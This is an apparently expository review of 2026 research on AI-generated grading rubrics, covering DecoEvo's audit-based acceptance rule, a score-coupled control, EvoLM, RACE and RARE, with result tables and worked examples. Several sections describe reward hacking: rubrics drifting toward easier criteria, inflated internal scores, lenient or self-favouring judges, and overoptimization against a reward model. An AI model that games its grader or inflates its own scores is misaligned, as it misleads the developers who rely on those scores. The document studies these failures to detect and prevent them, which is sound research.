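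Errors of this kind matter less for averages than for single answers. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) regraded HealthBench answers with three strong models from different families. The graders' agreement on individual comparisons was only fair, but the totals over roughly 2,000 pairs of answers were comparatively stable. A uniformly strict or lenient grader would affect all three methods alike, but a bias toward a feature such as length would favor some methods over others if their answers differed in that feature. Each of the five benchmarks has its own official grading procedure, which makes it less likely that one grader's bias explains the whole pattern. A half-point loss on one benchmark is weak evidence, but the pattern across benchmarks is stronger evidence.

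### Was the control a fair one?

Chen and colleagues built the control themselves, and a poor result for it makes their method look better. A developer who wanted to select rubrics by score would probably add protection against drift, so the experiment tests a simpler version of the rule than most people would use.

The control's selection rule is realistic, however. *Elmes* (2026) describes a system for building evaluation rubrics in education that uses a similar rule. The system revises a prompt that generates question-answer pairs together with the criteria that score them. It keeps the pairs and criteria with the highest average score, and returns to them if a later update lowers that score. Stricter or fairer criteria could therefore be discarded because they lower the score. Unlike the control, the system also has safeguards. It may reword a criterion's description and scoring examples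 but not change its name or weight, and it checks separately for drift.

Another result in *DecoEvo* helps to separate the acceptance rule from the mere fact of changing rubrics. Chen and colleagues ran a version of their main system without the verification step, so that proposed generator edits went in unchecked. On HealthBench, this gave:

| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
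| Rubric generator fixed (SkillOpt) | 41.7 | 39.9 | 43.0 |
| Generator edits accepted unchecked | 42.4 | 39.1 | 42.5 |
| Generator edits accepted by score | 40.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 |

With GPT-4o, selecting edits by score was 2.1 points worse than using no selection. The proposed edits helped the solver on balance, but the score test seems to have filtered out the useful ones. With Qwen3-8B, about a third of the loss relative to SkillOpt remains without the score test, and with Qwen3-4B most of it remains, perhaps because the smaller models proposed worse edits. The case against selecting by score is therefore strongest for GPT-4o.

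All of these runs use one model in every role, so if the solver doesn't know that a drug interaction matters, the judge and the generator probably don't either. The experiment doesn't show whether a separate, stronger judge would have limited the damage, or whether the rule would have done just as much harm by deleting criteria that the stronger judge marked correctly.

### The internal score stayed high while the gold score fell

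To see when the solver went wrong, which the final results don't show, the researchers kept a further set of HealthBench questions out of every update and decision. At each saved stage of the GPT-4o runs, they graded the solver's answers to these questions twice, once with the training judge and the current generated rubrics, and once with the official grader and the gold rubrics.

The score-coupled solver's score under the gold rubrics rose, peaked and then declined, while SkillOpt's leveled off without a comparable fall. The score-coupled solver's internal score was still high at the end, at 89.1, so a developer who saw only that score would have had no reason to stop or return to an earlier version.

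The difference between 89.1 and a HealthBench score of around 40 does not measure the amount of inflation, because the two numbers come from different rubrics, judges and formulas. HealthBench subtracts points for faults, while the generated rubrics contain only positive requirements. Internal scores from different stages are not comparable either, as Chen and colleagues point out. The trajectory does establish a gap between score and quality.

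That gap could come from an easier rubric or from a lenient judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports training runs in which the reward rose while a panel of three stronger judges found that the answers satisfied less of the rubric. The training judge had given high marks on some criteria even when the answer contained none of the required information. Mahmoud and colleagues had found a similar divergence with a fixed rubric and a weak judge. The judge in the score-coupled runs was GPT-4o itself, so some of the 89.1 may be credit for criteria that the answers did not meet.

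### The criteria moved away from the gold rubrics

Chen and colleagues therefore also examined the criteria without grading any answers. For the GPT-4o runs, they compared the rubrics that each final generator wrote with the gold rubrics for the same questions. They used a separate model, GPT-5.5, to classify whether two criteria expressed the same requirement. Its balanced accuracy was 91.3% on 150 test pairs that people had labeled.

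The comparison gives two percentages. Precision is the share of generated criteria that match something in the gold rubric, and recall is the share of gold criteria that the generated rubric covers. F1 combines them into one figure that is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, SkillOpt | 54.2 | 37.8 | 44.6 |
| HealthBench, score-coupled | 47.5 | 32.1 | 38.3 |
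| WritingBench, SkillOpt | 57.6 | 41.3 | 48.1 |
| WritingBench, score-coupled | 51.8 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| ResearchQA, SkillOpt | 55.9 | 39.7 | 46.4 |
| ResearchQA, score-coupled | 49.3 | 34.8 | 40.8 |

SkillOpt never changes its rubric generator, and the score-coupled system starts from the same one. The SkillOpt rows therefore show the score-coupled generator's starting performance, and its F1 fell by 5.3 to 6.3 points during optimization. On HealthBench, its rubrics covered about 38 of every 100 gold criteria at the start and about 32 at the end.

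This is the best evidence that the rubrics themselves deteriorated, because a lenient judge of answers cannot affect it. If the generator had only dropped criteria at random, recall would have fallen but precision would have stayed about the same. Both fell, so the generator must have disproportionately dropped criteria that matched the gold rubrics, added criteria that didn't, or both. The rule could cause either change, as the deleted maximum dose and the redundant criterion in the headache example show.

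Overlap does not measure difficulty, however. A generated criterion may match nothing in the gold rubric and still be hard to meet, or even be a sensible requirement that the benchmark's writers left out. The claim that the rubrics got easier is therefore an inference, but I find it persuasive because the acceptance rule favors changes that raise an unchanged solver's score, the internal score ended high, and the criteria drifted away from an outside standard.

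Regrading the same answers under different rubrics would test it directly. *Elmes* checks for drift this way. It stores a small set of question-answer pairs after the first round and scores them again with later versions of the criteria, and a large change in their scores is a sign that the criteria have drifted. In the score-coupled runs, one judge could score the untouched model's answers under the first and last sets of generated rubrics. *DecoEvo*'s main text reports no such test.

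### Accepting rubric changes on other evidence

Researchers can also use the same regrading to decide which rubric changes to accept. In *SkillRubric*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents that answer questions using images, web searches and code. They alternate between revising the agent's written guidance and revising its rubrics, so that they can tell which one caused a gain. To test a new rubric, they apply the old and new versions to the same stored attempts. A fixed evaluator has already judged whether the agent succeeded in each attempt. They accept the new rubric if it agrees better with those judgments, provided that the improvement doesn't come from making the criteria more lenient overall.

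Under this rule, revising the rubrics while holding the guidance fixed raised average success on eight benchmarks from 13.6% to 16.3% for one small model and from 25.5% to 26.3% for another. The second gain is slight, especially as the agents attempted each test task only once. Most of Jiang and colleagues' tasks have a reference answer, so a fixed evaluator can check whether an attempt succeeded without using the rubric. Chen and colleagues lacked this advantage, since medical conversations and short stories seldom have reference answers.

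## DecoEvo: choosing rubric changes by audits instead of scores

Chen and colleagues have no known outcomes to check a new rubric against, so they need other evidence. In DecoEvo, the system they tested with the score-coupled runs, a language model audits the rubrics for faults. DecoEvo keeps a rubric change only if it repairs such faults on questions that weren't used to write the change.

In a score-decoupled update, the system may replace a generator skill $g$ with $g'$, but it may not use the solver's average scores, $J(s,g)$ and $J(s,g')$, or the difference between them as its objective when proposing the replacement or deciding whether to accept it. In both steps, it may use the questions, the generated rubrics, the audit records and the scores of individual answers. One of the audits needs the individual scores to find answers that the rubric doesn't distinguish.

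### The solver's turn

DecoEvo runs a fast loop that edits the solver's skill and a slower one that edits the generator's. The fast loop works as it does in the score-coupled runs. The judge explains each failure, a rewriter turns recurring failures into general advice, and the edited skill has to beat the old one by a small margin on the same cached rubrics.

The slower loop starts after a set number of solver steps, or sooner if several solver edits in a row fail that test. Repeated failures may mean the rubrics no longer expose anything the solver can fix. The solver's score therefore still affects when DecoEvo revises the generator, but not which revision it keeps.

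### Auditing a rubric without seeing any answers

The *structural audit* checks a rubric for missing requirements. The auditor receives the question, the generated rubric and a short specification for that type of task, but no answer and no score. It returns an adequacy score between 0 and 1, a rationale that must cite the question or the rubric, and a suggested repair. For the headache question, the rationale might be that no criterion covers people who should avoid ibuprofen. Because the auditor sees no answers, it cannot favor criteria that the current solver happens to meet, and its repairs can require something the solver has never done.

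Chen and colleagues fix the specification before optimization and base it on the benchmark's public task description and evaluation instructions. The gold rubrics for individual questions stay hidden, but the auditor still starts with the benchmark's published description of good answers. A developer with a new task would have to write their own.

### Comparing two answers that the rubric scores alike

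The *near-tie audit* starts with several answers the solver has written to the same question. The system scores them with the current rubric and picks pairs with equal or nearly equal scores.

If the five headache criteria have equal weights, an answer that meets four of them scores 0.8. Two answers both recommend ibuprofen, give the dose and interval, state the maximum daily amount and use plain language. Neither tells the user to see a doctor first, so each misses one criterion and scores 0.8. Only the first answer warns people with stomach ulcers not to take ibuprofen.

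The auditor first reads the question and the two answers without the rubric or the scores, because seeing them might lead it to repeat the rubric's verdict that the answers are equally good. It picks the better answer or calls them equivalent, and gives a reason. The system discards any pair the auditor calls equivalent. If the auditor prefers one answer, it then sees the rubric and the verdict on each criterion, explains why the rubric missed the difference, and proposes a principle that would catch it.

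Suppose a revised generator adds a sixth criterion for the warning. The first answer now meets 5 of 6 criteria and the second meets 4 of 6:

$$\frac{5}{6} - \frac{4}{6} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.17$$

DecoEvo counts the near-tie as resolved if this margin reaches a preset minimum, $\gamma$. With a minimum of 0.1, the new criterion passes. If these were the only answers, the score-coupled rule would have rejected it because their average score falls from 0.80 to 0.75.

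The margin also depends on the rest of the rubric. If the generator drops the criterion on the maximum daily amount, which both answers meet, their scores become 4/5 and 3/5 and the margin grows to 0.20. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, only the rubric without that criterion would pass. In general, when a single criterion of weight $w$ separates two answers and the rubric's total weight is $W$, the margin is $w/W$, so this test slightly favors short rubrics. The structural audit has to offset this by giving the rubric without the criterion a lower adequacy score.

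### Accepting a change to the generator

By this stage, DecoEvo has collected remarks about particular questions. The rewriter turns the recurring ones into general rules for the generator's skill, because correcting the rubric for one headache question would help only with that question.

The candidate skill then faces held-out questions, whose audit records the rewriter never sees. DecoEvo measures the old and new skills on two scales. $\Phi_{\text{str}}$ is the average adequacy score, and $\Phi_{\text{ctr}}$ is the share of near-ties resolved, averaged so that each question counts equally. The answers, the pairs and the auditor's preferences stay the same for both skills, and only the rubrics differ. If $\Delta_k$ is the change on scale $k$, the system accepts the candidate when

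$$\max_k \Delta_k > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \min_k \Delta_k \ge -\eta$$

At least one audit must improve by more than $\delta$, and neither may worsen by more than the tolerance $\eta$. If there are no usable near-ties, only the structural audit counts. With invented values of 0.02 for $\delta$ and 0.01 for $\eta$, a candidate that resolves 30% of the near-ties still fails if it lowers average adequacy from 0.70 to 0.66, but passes if adequacy falls only to 0.695.

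The near-tie half of this rule gives less protection than it seems to. It tests only pairs that the current rubric fails to separate. If $\gamma$ is larger than the score gap that defines a near-tie, the current generator resolves none of these pairs, so a candidate can't do worse. But the candidate may have stopped separating other answers that the old rubric ranked correctly, and those pairs aren't in the test. Jiang and colleagues avoid this gap by regrading a whole set of fresh attempts, not just the ones on which the old rubric failed. In DecoEvo, only the structural audit can catch such a loss, and it lets each accepted edit lose as much as $\eta$, so small losses can add up over a long run.

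### Gains over optimizing the solver alone

Chen and colleagues ran DecoEvo on the same five benchmarks as the score-coupled control. The table shows DecoEvo's lead over SkillOpt, the solver-only baseline, in points under the gold rubrics.

| Model | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | WritingBench | Creative Writing | ResearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 3.10 |
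| Qwen3-4B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.78 |

DecoEvo had the highest mean score in all 15 cases. Its gains over SkillOpt are small in absolute terms, but SkillOpt had improved on the untouched models by only 0.5 to 1.3 points on average. The largest gain, on ResearchQA with GPT-4o, is slightly inflated because SkillOpt had made the solver worse there. The gain over the untouched model is 4.1 points.

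The 95% confidence intervals for the three averages are 2.88 to 3.32 for GPT-4o, 1.42 to 2.06 for Qwen3-4B and 1.69 to 1.87 for Qwen3-8B. They come from five matched runs, so they show that the gains would probably appear again in a rerun. They are much weaker evidence that the gains would hold with a different set of questions or a different grader.

DecoEvo's average lead is larger over the score-coupled control, at 4.6 points with GPT-4o and 2.5 and 2.8 with the Qwen models. The control differs only in how it accepts generator edits, so this comparison is the most direct evidence for the acceptance rule.

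The solver's skill also worked on benchmarks that were not used during optimization. With both Qwen models, the skill optimized on WritingBench produced a larger gain on Creative Writing than on WritingBench. This suggests that the skill contains more than corrections to particular training questions, although both benchmarks test writing and the other transfer test stays within medicine.

### What each part contributes

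On HealthBench, the researchers also removed one part of DecoEvo at a time and reran the optimization. The score fell by these amounts:

| Part removed | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out verification of generator edits | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Near-tie audit | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Distillation into general rules | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Structural audit | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Preference for near-ties over other pairs | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
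| Hiding the rubric during the comparison | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Verification matters most. The runs without it are the ones with unchecked edits that left both Qwen solvers below SkillOpt.

The two audits also depend on each other, at least in the smaller models. With Qwen3-4B, the near-tie audit alone beats SkillOpt by 0.3 points and the structural audit alone falls 0.1 short, but together they gain 1.6. With Qwen3-8B, the gains are 0.7, 0.3 and 2.2. The separate gains nearly add up to the joint gain only with GPT-4o, where they are 1.9 and 1.5 against 3.6. A likely reason is that each audit can both suggest edits and veto them. With only the near-tie audit, nothing prevents an edit that deletes the dose limit to widen a margin. The experiment doesn't test the suggestions and vetoes separately, so this is a guess.

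### Compute, task knowledge and direct feedback

DecoEvo uses about 1.9 times as many tokens as SkillOpt, and its auditor has a task specification that SkillOpt lacks. Either advantage might explain the gains, even if changing the rubrics didn't help. The audits might also help just by describing the solver's weaknesses, in which case the system could pass their findings straight to the solver. Chen and colleagues tested all three explanations on HealthBench. The table shows each variant's gain over SkillOpt.

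| Variant | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task specification added to a fixed generator | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Extra solver updates, up to DecoEvo's budget | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Audit findings sent straight to the solver | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| DecoEvo | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Extra computation and the specification each explain only a small part of the gain. Direct feedback explains about half of it and uses almost as many tokens as DecoEvo (41.2 million per run with GPT-4o, compared with 41.7 million). A developer who doesn't want a rubric that changes could therefore keep the generator fixed, send the audit findings to the solver and still get a good part of the gain.

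Chen and colleagues attribute the other half to persistence. A rule in the generator's skill shapes every later rubric, whereas a remark to the solver affects only one rewrite. The solver's acceptance test probably also contributes. An edit might teach the solver to warn about stomach ulcers, for example. If the rubric has no criterion for that warning, the edit earns no points and may fail the test. Once the rubric includes the criterion, the same edit raises the score.

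The extra cost falls on development only, since the finished product keeps the solver's skill and discards the generator.

### Closer to the gold rubrics

Higher gold scores don't show that the generated rubrics got better, so the researchers repeated the criterion-matching test that had exposed the drift in the score-coupled runs. With GPT-4o, overlap with the gold rubrics, measured by F1, rose by about 12 points on each of the three benchmarks used for optimization:

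| | SkillOpt | DecoEvo |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 44.6 | 56.9 |
| WritingBench | 48.1 | 60.3 |
| ResearchQA | 46.4 | 58.7 |

On HealthBench, coverage of the gold criteria rose from 37.8% to 51.4%, and the share of generated criteria that matched a gold criterion rose from 54.2% to 63.7%. A generator can increase coverage just by writing longer rubrics, but then the share that matched would usually fall.

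Part of this rise may come from the task specification, because it draws on the benchmarks' evaluation instructions. An overlap score for the fixed generator with the specification added would show how much, but the main results include only that variant's HealthBench score.

### The coupling that remains

Score decoupling removes one way the solver can influence the rubric, but the solver can still influence it through the near-ties, because it writes both answers in every pair. If it never mentions stomach ulcers, no pair will differ on that point, and the audit can't discover it. Rare behavior is nearly as hard to catch. Suppose the solver mentions ulcers in 5% of its answers and the system samples four answers per question. The chance that at least one of the four mentions them is only 19% ($1 - 0.95^4$), and that answer must also nearly tie with another. The structural audit isn't limited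 to differences between the solver's answers, but it relies on the auditor to think of the omission unprompted. *RubricArmor* searches for defective answers that a rubric would pass, instead of waiting for the solver to produce them.

The bigger problem is that a single frozen model fills every role, as in the score-coupled control, and in DecoEvo those roles include the auditors. If GPT-4o can't identify a drug as dangerous in pregnancy, the structural auditor passes a rubric that lacks that warning, and the near-tie auditor may pick the answer that omits it because that answer is shorter. Held-out questions don't help, since the same model audits those too.

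The overlap results partly ease this worry. The frozen model raised its own coverage of the HealthBench criteria by nearly 14 percentage points without any new knowledge, so it could recognize many of the criteria it had originally omitted when it was asked in a different way. Nearly half of the gold criteria still had no match. Some of those may be real blind spots, and physicians themselves may disagree about others.

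A model may also be too generous to its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge one another's answers criterion by criterion. On programming problems, checked by unit tests, Qwen3-4B wrongly passed its own failures 2.2 times as often as those of unrelated models. On HealthBench, checked against a majority vote of five larger models, its ratio was 0.96, which indicates no self-preference, but another small model overrated itself by nearly 11 points. GPT-4o was not among the twelve. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives some evidence against the bias. It found gaps of only 0.012 and 0.003 between the scores that judges gave to two model families, but it tested only one model per family, so it can't rule out the bias elsewhere.

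Self-preference should do little harm to the near-tie comparison, because both answers come from the same model. It could do more harm in the next step. If the judge credits both answers with a warning that only one contains, the margin is zero and DecoEvo may reject a good criterion.

Using a different model as the auditor is the obvious remedy, and Chen and colleagues list it among the experiments still to do. It would probably help only in part, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for correlated observations then gives

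$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

so ten judges carry about as much information as three or four independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap is greater between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models. The best auditor for GPT-4o might thus be a capable model from another company, but even that one would miss some of the same things. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports shared errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model from other vendors.

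Evidence from outside the loop would help more. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan et al., 2026) also uses one model throughout to improve an agent's harness, but it uses its changing rubrics only to diagnose weaknesses. It keeps a change to the harness only if the agent scores higher on separate validation tasks, which the benchmark's own evaluator marks. A mistaken criterion can therefore waste an attempt but can't lower the standard for accepting changes. *DUET* (Gao, Pal et al., 2026) also runs the solver and grader on one model, but selects the final versions using labeled validation tasks.

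DecoEvo seems to have received no independent replication and little published criticism between its release in July 2026 and early October. One reader of Chen and colleagues' paper, commenting on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, welcomed the method but asked how much it depends on the quality of the first rubrics. A poor initial generator would give the solver bad advice before the first audit, and the near-ties would then come from the solver's answers. The main experiments don't answer this question because they don't vary the initial generator within DecoEvo.

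## Rubric writers trained to tell better answers from worse ones

DecoEvo edits a generator's instructions and audits each edit. Developers who train the generator's weights need a faster measure, because they must score each of the many thousands of rubrics it writes during training. Using the solver's average score would reward the generator for writing easy criteria. Several systems from 2026 instead take two answers to the same question, treat one as better, and reward the generator when a judge using its rubric scores that answer higher.

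### Rewarding the gap between two answers

Suppose the solver that wrote the headache answer has since learned to add a warning for people with stomach ulcers. The original rubric has no criterion for the warning, so the old and new answers both score 0.70. The table shows what happens when the generator adds one criterion of weight 3.

| Rubric | New answer | Old answer | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
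| Original | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Adds "says who should avoid ibuprofen" | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Adds "recommends a medicine sold without a prescription" | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |

A score-coupled rule selects the last rubric because it has the highest average score. A rule that rewards the gap between the two answers' scores selects the rubric with the safety criterion, and under this rule, making a rubric easier for both answers does not increase the generator's reward.

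However, as in DecoEvo's near-tie audit, the gap widens slightly if the generator deletes a useful criterion on which both answers get the same verdict, such as the one on the maximum daily amount.

### How EvoLM makes its pairs

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model, Qwen3-8B, as both solver and rubric generator, with a different prompt for each role. Training alternates between 50 steps of updates to the solver and 50 to the generator. The judge, Qwen3-1.7B, is about a fifth of the size and never changes.

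Each pair consists of a preferred answer from the current solver and an answer from 20 to 100 solver steps earlier. The researchers call this *temporal contrast*. The method assumes, without checking, that the newer answer is better, because training is supposed to improve the solver.

Li and colleagues tried two other kinds of pair. In one, the solver reads an answer, guesses the question it was responding to, and answers the guessed question. The original answer counts as better because it addresses the real question. In the other, the solver answers once with the rubric in its prompt and once without, and the answer written with the rubric counts as better. The method section describes a mixture of all three kinds as the default, but the results list temporal contrast alone as the main run.

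The simplest reward is binary, 1 if the judge ranks the pair correctly and 0 if not. EvoLM's main run uses the size of the gap instead:

$$R = 0.7\,\big[J(r,a^+) - J(r,a^-)\big] + 0.3\,F(r)$$

$J(r,a)$ is the judge's score for answer $a$ under rubric $r$, $a^+$ is the preferred answer, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric follows the required format. Without the format term, the generator starts producing output that a program can't parse. With the binary reward and no format term, only 23% of rubrics were valid after 1,000 steps, compared with 99% in the main run. Yet the solver did just as well, averaging 69.5 on outside benchmarks against 69.3 for the main run.

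### Gains on outside benchmarks came from coding

Those averages cover twelve benchmarks. A program can check the answers on eleven of them, so a lenient rubric can't inflate those scores. The table compares EvoLM with four other ways of scoring the solver during training and separates the two coding benchmarks from the other ten.

| Source of the training score | All twelve | Two coding | Other ten |
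|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | 69.3 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
| Generator trained first, then frozen | 68.3 | 74.0 | 67.2 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B as generator | 67.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4.1 as generator | 66.7 | 61.9 | 67.7 |
| Reward model without a rubric | 59.7 | 57.1 | 60.2 |

EvoLM's whole lead over the fixed rubric generators comes from coding. On the other ten benchmarks, the three solvers' average scores are within 0.2 points of one another. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended writing, EvoLM scored 42.2, while the solver with rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 45.9 and the one with rubrics from GPT-4.1 scored 45.5.

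The coding result may be partly luck. The researchers repeated the training with six judges, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In order of judge size, the scores on the coding benchmark HumanEval+ were 78.8, 86.2, 72.3, 72.9, 85.1 and 76.6. A real effect of judge size would be unlikely to rise and fall so irregularly. The main run's 86.2 is the highest of the six. In a separate test on OLMo-3-7B, a model from another family, EvoLM averaged 64.0 and a fixed generator 63.9.

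Evidence about the rubrics themselves is a little better. Li and colleagues took pairs of answers to HealthBench questions and ranked them with the physicians' rubrics, using GPT-4.1 to apply them. The small judge agreed with this ranking on 58.4% of pairs with EvoLM's rubrics and 52.5% with GPT-4.1's, while guessing would give about 50%. EvoLM had not trained specifically on medical data, so the improvement carried over to new material.

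How well a scorer ranks stored answers is also a poor guide to how useful it is in training. On RewardBench 2, a set of answers with known preferences, the reward model without a rubric chose correctly 86.4% of the time, while the small judge using EvoLM's rubrics did so 46.0% of the time. Yet training with the reward model produced by far the weakest solver. Li and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization, the pattern Gao and colleagues measured in which optimizing against a reward model first improves answers and then makes them worse.

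### What EvoLM's rubrics became

The researchers compared rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B with those from the trained generator on 100 prompts. Criteria that were only a short label (40 characters or fewer) fell from 21.9% to 0.3%. Criteria containing a specific expected value, such as a number, a formula or an exact phrase, rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. The average rubric shrank from five criteria to three, but each criterion was about twice as long.

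One prompt required a three-paragraph summary that used the word "innovation" at least twice in each paragraph and avoided two other words. The untrained model wrote criteria such as "Keyword Frequency", so the judge had to work out which keyword was meant and how often it had to appear. The trained generator put the words and the count into the criterion, which gives a small judge a fair chance of applying it correctly.

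Another prompt was to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria, including one for using a correct method. The trained generator put 80% of the weight on a single criterion containing the answer, 144, so the judge only had to look for that number instead of following a proof.

That 80% comes mostly from the prompt rather than from training. The generator's instructions call for a "dealbreaker" criterion on questions with short answers, suggest the wording "the answer is equivalent to XXX", and give 0.8 as an example weight. By step 100, the rectangle rubric already had 144 in a criterion of weight 0.80. Across all the prompts, an untrained generator put 68% of the weight on its heaviest criterion, slightly more than the trained one's 64%. Training made the criteria more detailed, but even that depended on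 the prompt. In a run whose instructions didn't mention dealbreakers, the share of criteria with expected values rose only from 5.1% to 7.3%.

### When the rubric contains the answer

An expected value is fairly safe when the generator copies it from the question, as with the user's request for "innovation" twice, because anyone can check the criterion against the question. If the generator has to work the value out, the criterion is only as reliable as the generator's own solution. The trained Qwen3-8B solved 95.8% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems but only 54.2% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, so the expected values it works out are probably wrong far more often on questions like GPQA's.

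Suppose the generator forgets to halve a number and writes that the rectangle's largest area is 24 × 24 = 576. A correct solution then scores at most 0.2, and a wrong one that makes the same mistake scores at least 0.8. The scores would be less wrong if the rubric spread its weight over the method, or if the judge could detect the error. The small judge is unlikely to do so because it was chosen for a task that needs no mathematics.

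In a real example close to this, EvoLM's criterion for the rectangle at step 500 gave the answer as 144 and described it as "the square of half the perimeter divided by 2". That phrase gives 12², or 144, if the division comes before the squaring, and 24²/2, or 288, if it comes after.

Training on the gap only sometimes corrects such errors. If the new and old answers both say 144, they both fail a criterion that says 576 and both pass one that says 144. The gap is zero either way, so the right and wrong rubrics get the same reward. If the new answer is the correct 144 and the old one is 576, the faulty rubric loses reward, as it should. But the solver and generator share their weights and may well make the same mistake. When the new answer is 576 and the old one is 144, the faulty criterion alone earns a gap of 0.8.

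Li and colleagues don't report how often the embedded answers were correct. Counting them on problems with known solutions would be a simple check.

Detailed criteria cause a different problem when a question has many good answers. When a user described a constant sense of dread, the trained generator's rubric gave 60% of the weight to offering coping strategies such as grounding techniques. A reply that first asked what had been happening might be better, but it would score badly.

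### RACE: pairs ordered by the old rubric

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a variant of EvoLM called RACE in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*. (They are not the group behind DecoEvo.) They first reran EvoLM's training and measured how often all eight sampled answers to a question received the same score, since the solver learns nothing from such questions. This happened for 27% to 32% of questions up to step 800 and 44% at step 1,000.

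Identical scores can mean that the answers are nearly identical or that the rubric misses the differences between them. RACE measures how much the answers vary in wording and meaning. If the answers vary but their scores barely differ, it treats the rubric as the cause and saves the question for training the generator. It also replaces the fixed 50-step schedule with one that starts generator training when high, nearly equal scores become common and stops it when the generator's reward levels off.

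For each saved question, RACE keeps the answers that scored highest and lowest under the old rubric. With $m$ for the gap between those two scores, a new rubric earns

$$R = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where "clip" limits the result to between −1 and 1. If the old rubric separated the answers by 0.02, a new one that separates them by 0.05 in the same direction earns the full reward. One that reverses the order earns a negative reward.

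This standard is strange because the order comes from a rubric that RACE has just found inadequate. If the old rubric scored the worse answer 0.02 higher, RACE trains the generator to widen that gap and penalizes any rubric that corrects the order. DecoEvo's near-tie audit avoids this by having the auditor choose the better answer before it sees the rubric.

RACE nevertheless averaged 73.0 on eight of EvoLM's twelve outside benchmarks, compared with EvoLM's 71.3, and scored higher on all eight. Chen, Jiang and colleagues ran RACE three times but took EvoLM's figures from the original paper. The eight benchmarks leave out AlpacaEval, so the comparison doesn't cover open-ended writing. The lead may also depend on tuning, since shortening the target length of the training phases alone lowered RACE's average to 71.4.

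Their rerun also serves as a check on EvoLM's rubrics. It ended with 11.8% label-only criteria, rather than 0.3%, and 14.5% with expected values. For the rectangle, the rerun's rubric required the correct maximum area without giving a number. Rubrics may generally move toward specific criteria, but how far they move evidently depends on the setup.

RACE did not eliminate identical scores either. They occurred in 24.5% of its groups of answers over the whole run, and in 95.5% of those groups every answer scored at least 0.8. A generator that learns to separate answers can still write criteria that all of them meet.

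### Removing criteria that every answer meets

Some systems remove such criteria as they appear. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-4B to write video scripts. The solver writes eight scripts for each request, and a judge scores them. Any criterion on which all eight get full marks becomes eligible for replacement. GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and writes up to three new criteria, each worth as many points as the one it replaces. The judge rescores the same eight scripts before the solver learns from them. GPT-5.4 is not trained, so RARE relies on the removal rule rather than a ranking reward.

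In one case, all eight scripts included everything the user had requested. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. A script that revealed its ghost to be a fear of failure, but left the supernatural events unexplained, went from full marks to zero on that part of the rubric.

Removal makes the internal score hard to interpret. Suppose eight scripts average 8 points out of 10, including 2 points for a criterion that they all meet. If they average 1.6 points on its replacement, the total drops to 7.6, although the scripts haven't changed. (The 1.6 is realistic, since scripts in RARE's best runs averaged 82% on new criteria.) The solver then learns to meet the new criterion and returns to 8, another criterion is replaced, and the total drops again. The solver can keep learning new skills this way while its internal score stays between 7.6 and 8. A developer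 who mistook the flat score for a lack of progress might stop training too early, which is the opposite of the mistake that the score-coupled runs could lead to.

A removed criterion may also still matter, because it would have penalized the first answer that failed to meet it. Tian and colleagues therefore went back to 940 replacements and had the judge apply both the old and new criteria to new scripts.

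| | Old criteria, average score | Scripts with full marks on old criteria | New criteria, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through training | 94.3% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| End of training | 95.7% | 90.4% | 93.1% |

The old criteria stood at 100% when RARE removed them because it had selected criteria on which eight scripts happened to get full marks. A fresh set of scripts would probably have scored slightly lower even if the solver hadn't changed, so the drop may not mean that the solver forgot anything. The rise between the two checkpoints gives the clearest picture of the solver's progress, since both were scored on the same criteria, and it suggests that the solver kept its earlier skills.

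The removal rule affects whether a rubric keeps criteria that every answer fails. RLER, an earlier method that Tian and colleagues adapted for comparison, protects the initial criteria but drops any later one that gives all eight answers the same score, including one that they all fail. If no headache answer ever stated the maximum dose, a later criterion requiring it would disappear, much as it did under the score-coupled rule. RARE keeps criteria that every answer fails.

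RARE's best version averaged 75.8 out of 100 on twelve fixed measures of script quality, compared with 72.0 for training with a fixed rubric for each request and 70.4 for the adapted RLER. GPT-5.4 both graded these scripts and wrote RARE's replacement criteria, so it may have favored qualities that its own criteria rewarded. This is less of a worry because Claude Sonnet 5, a model from a different company, and a panel of five doctoral students also preferred RARE's scripts. The students compared 60 pairs without knowing which script was which. By majority vote, RARE won 38 and lost 13, and the other nine were undecided.

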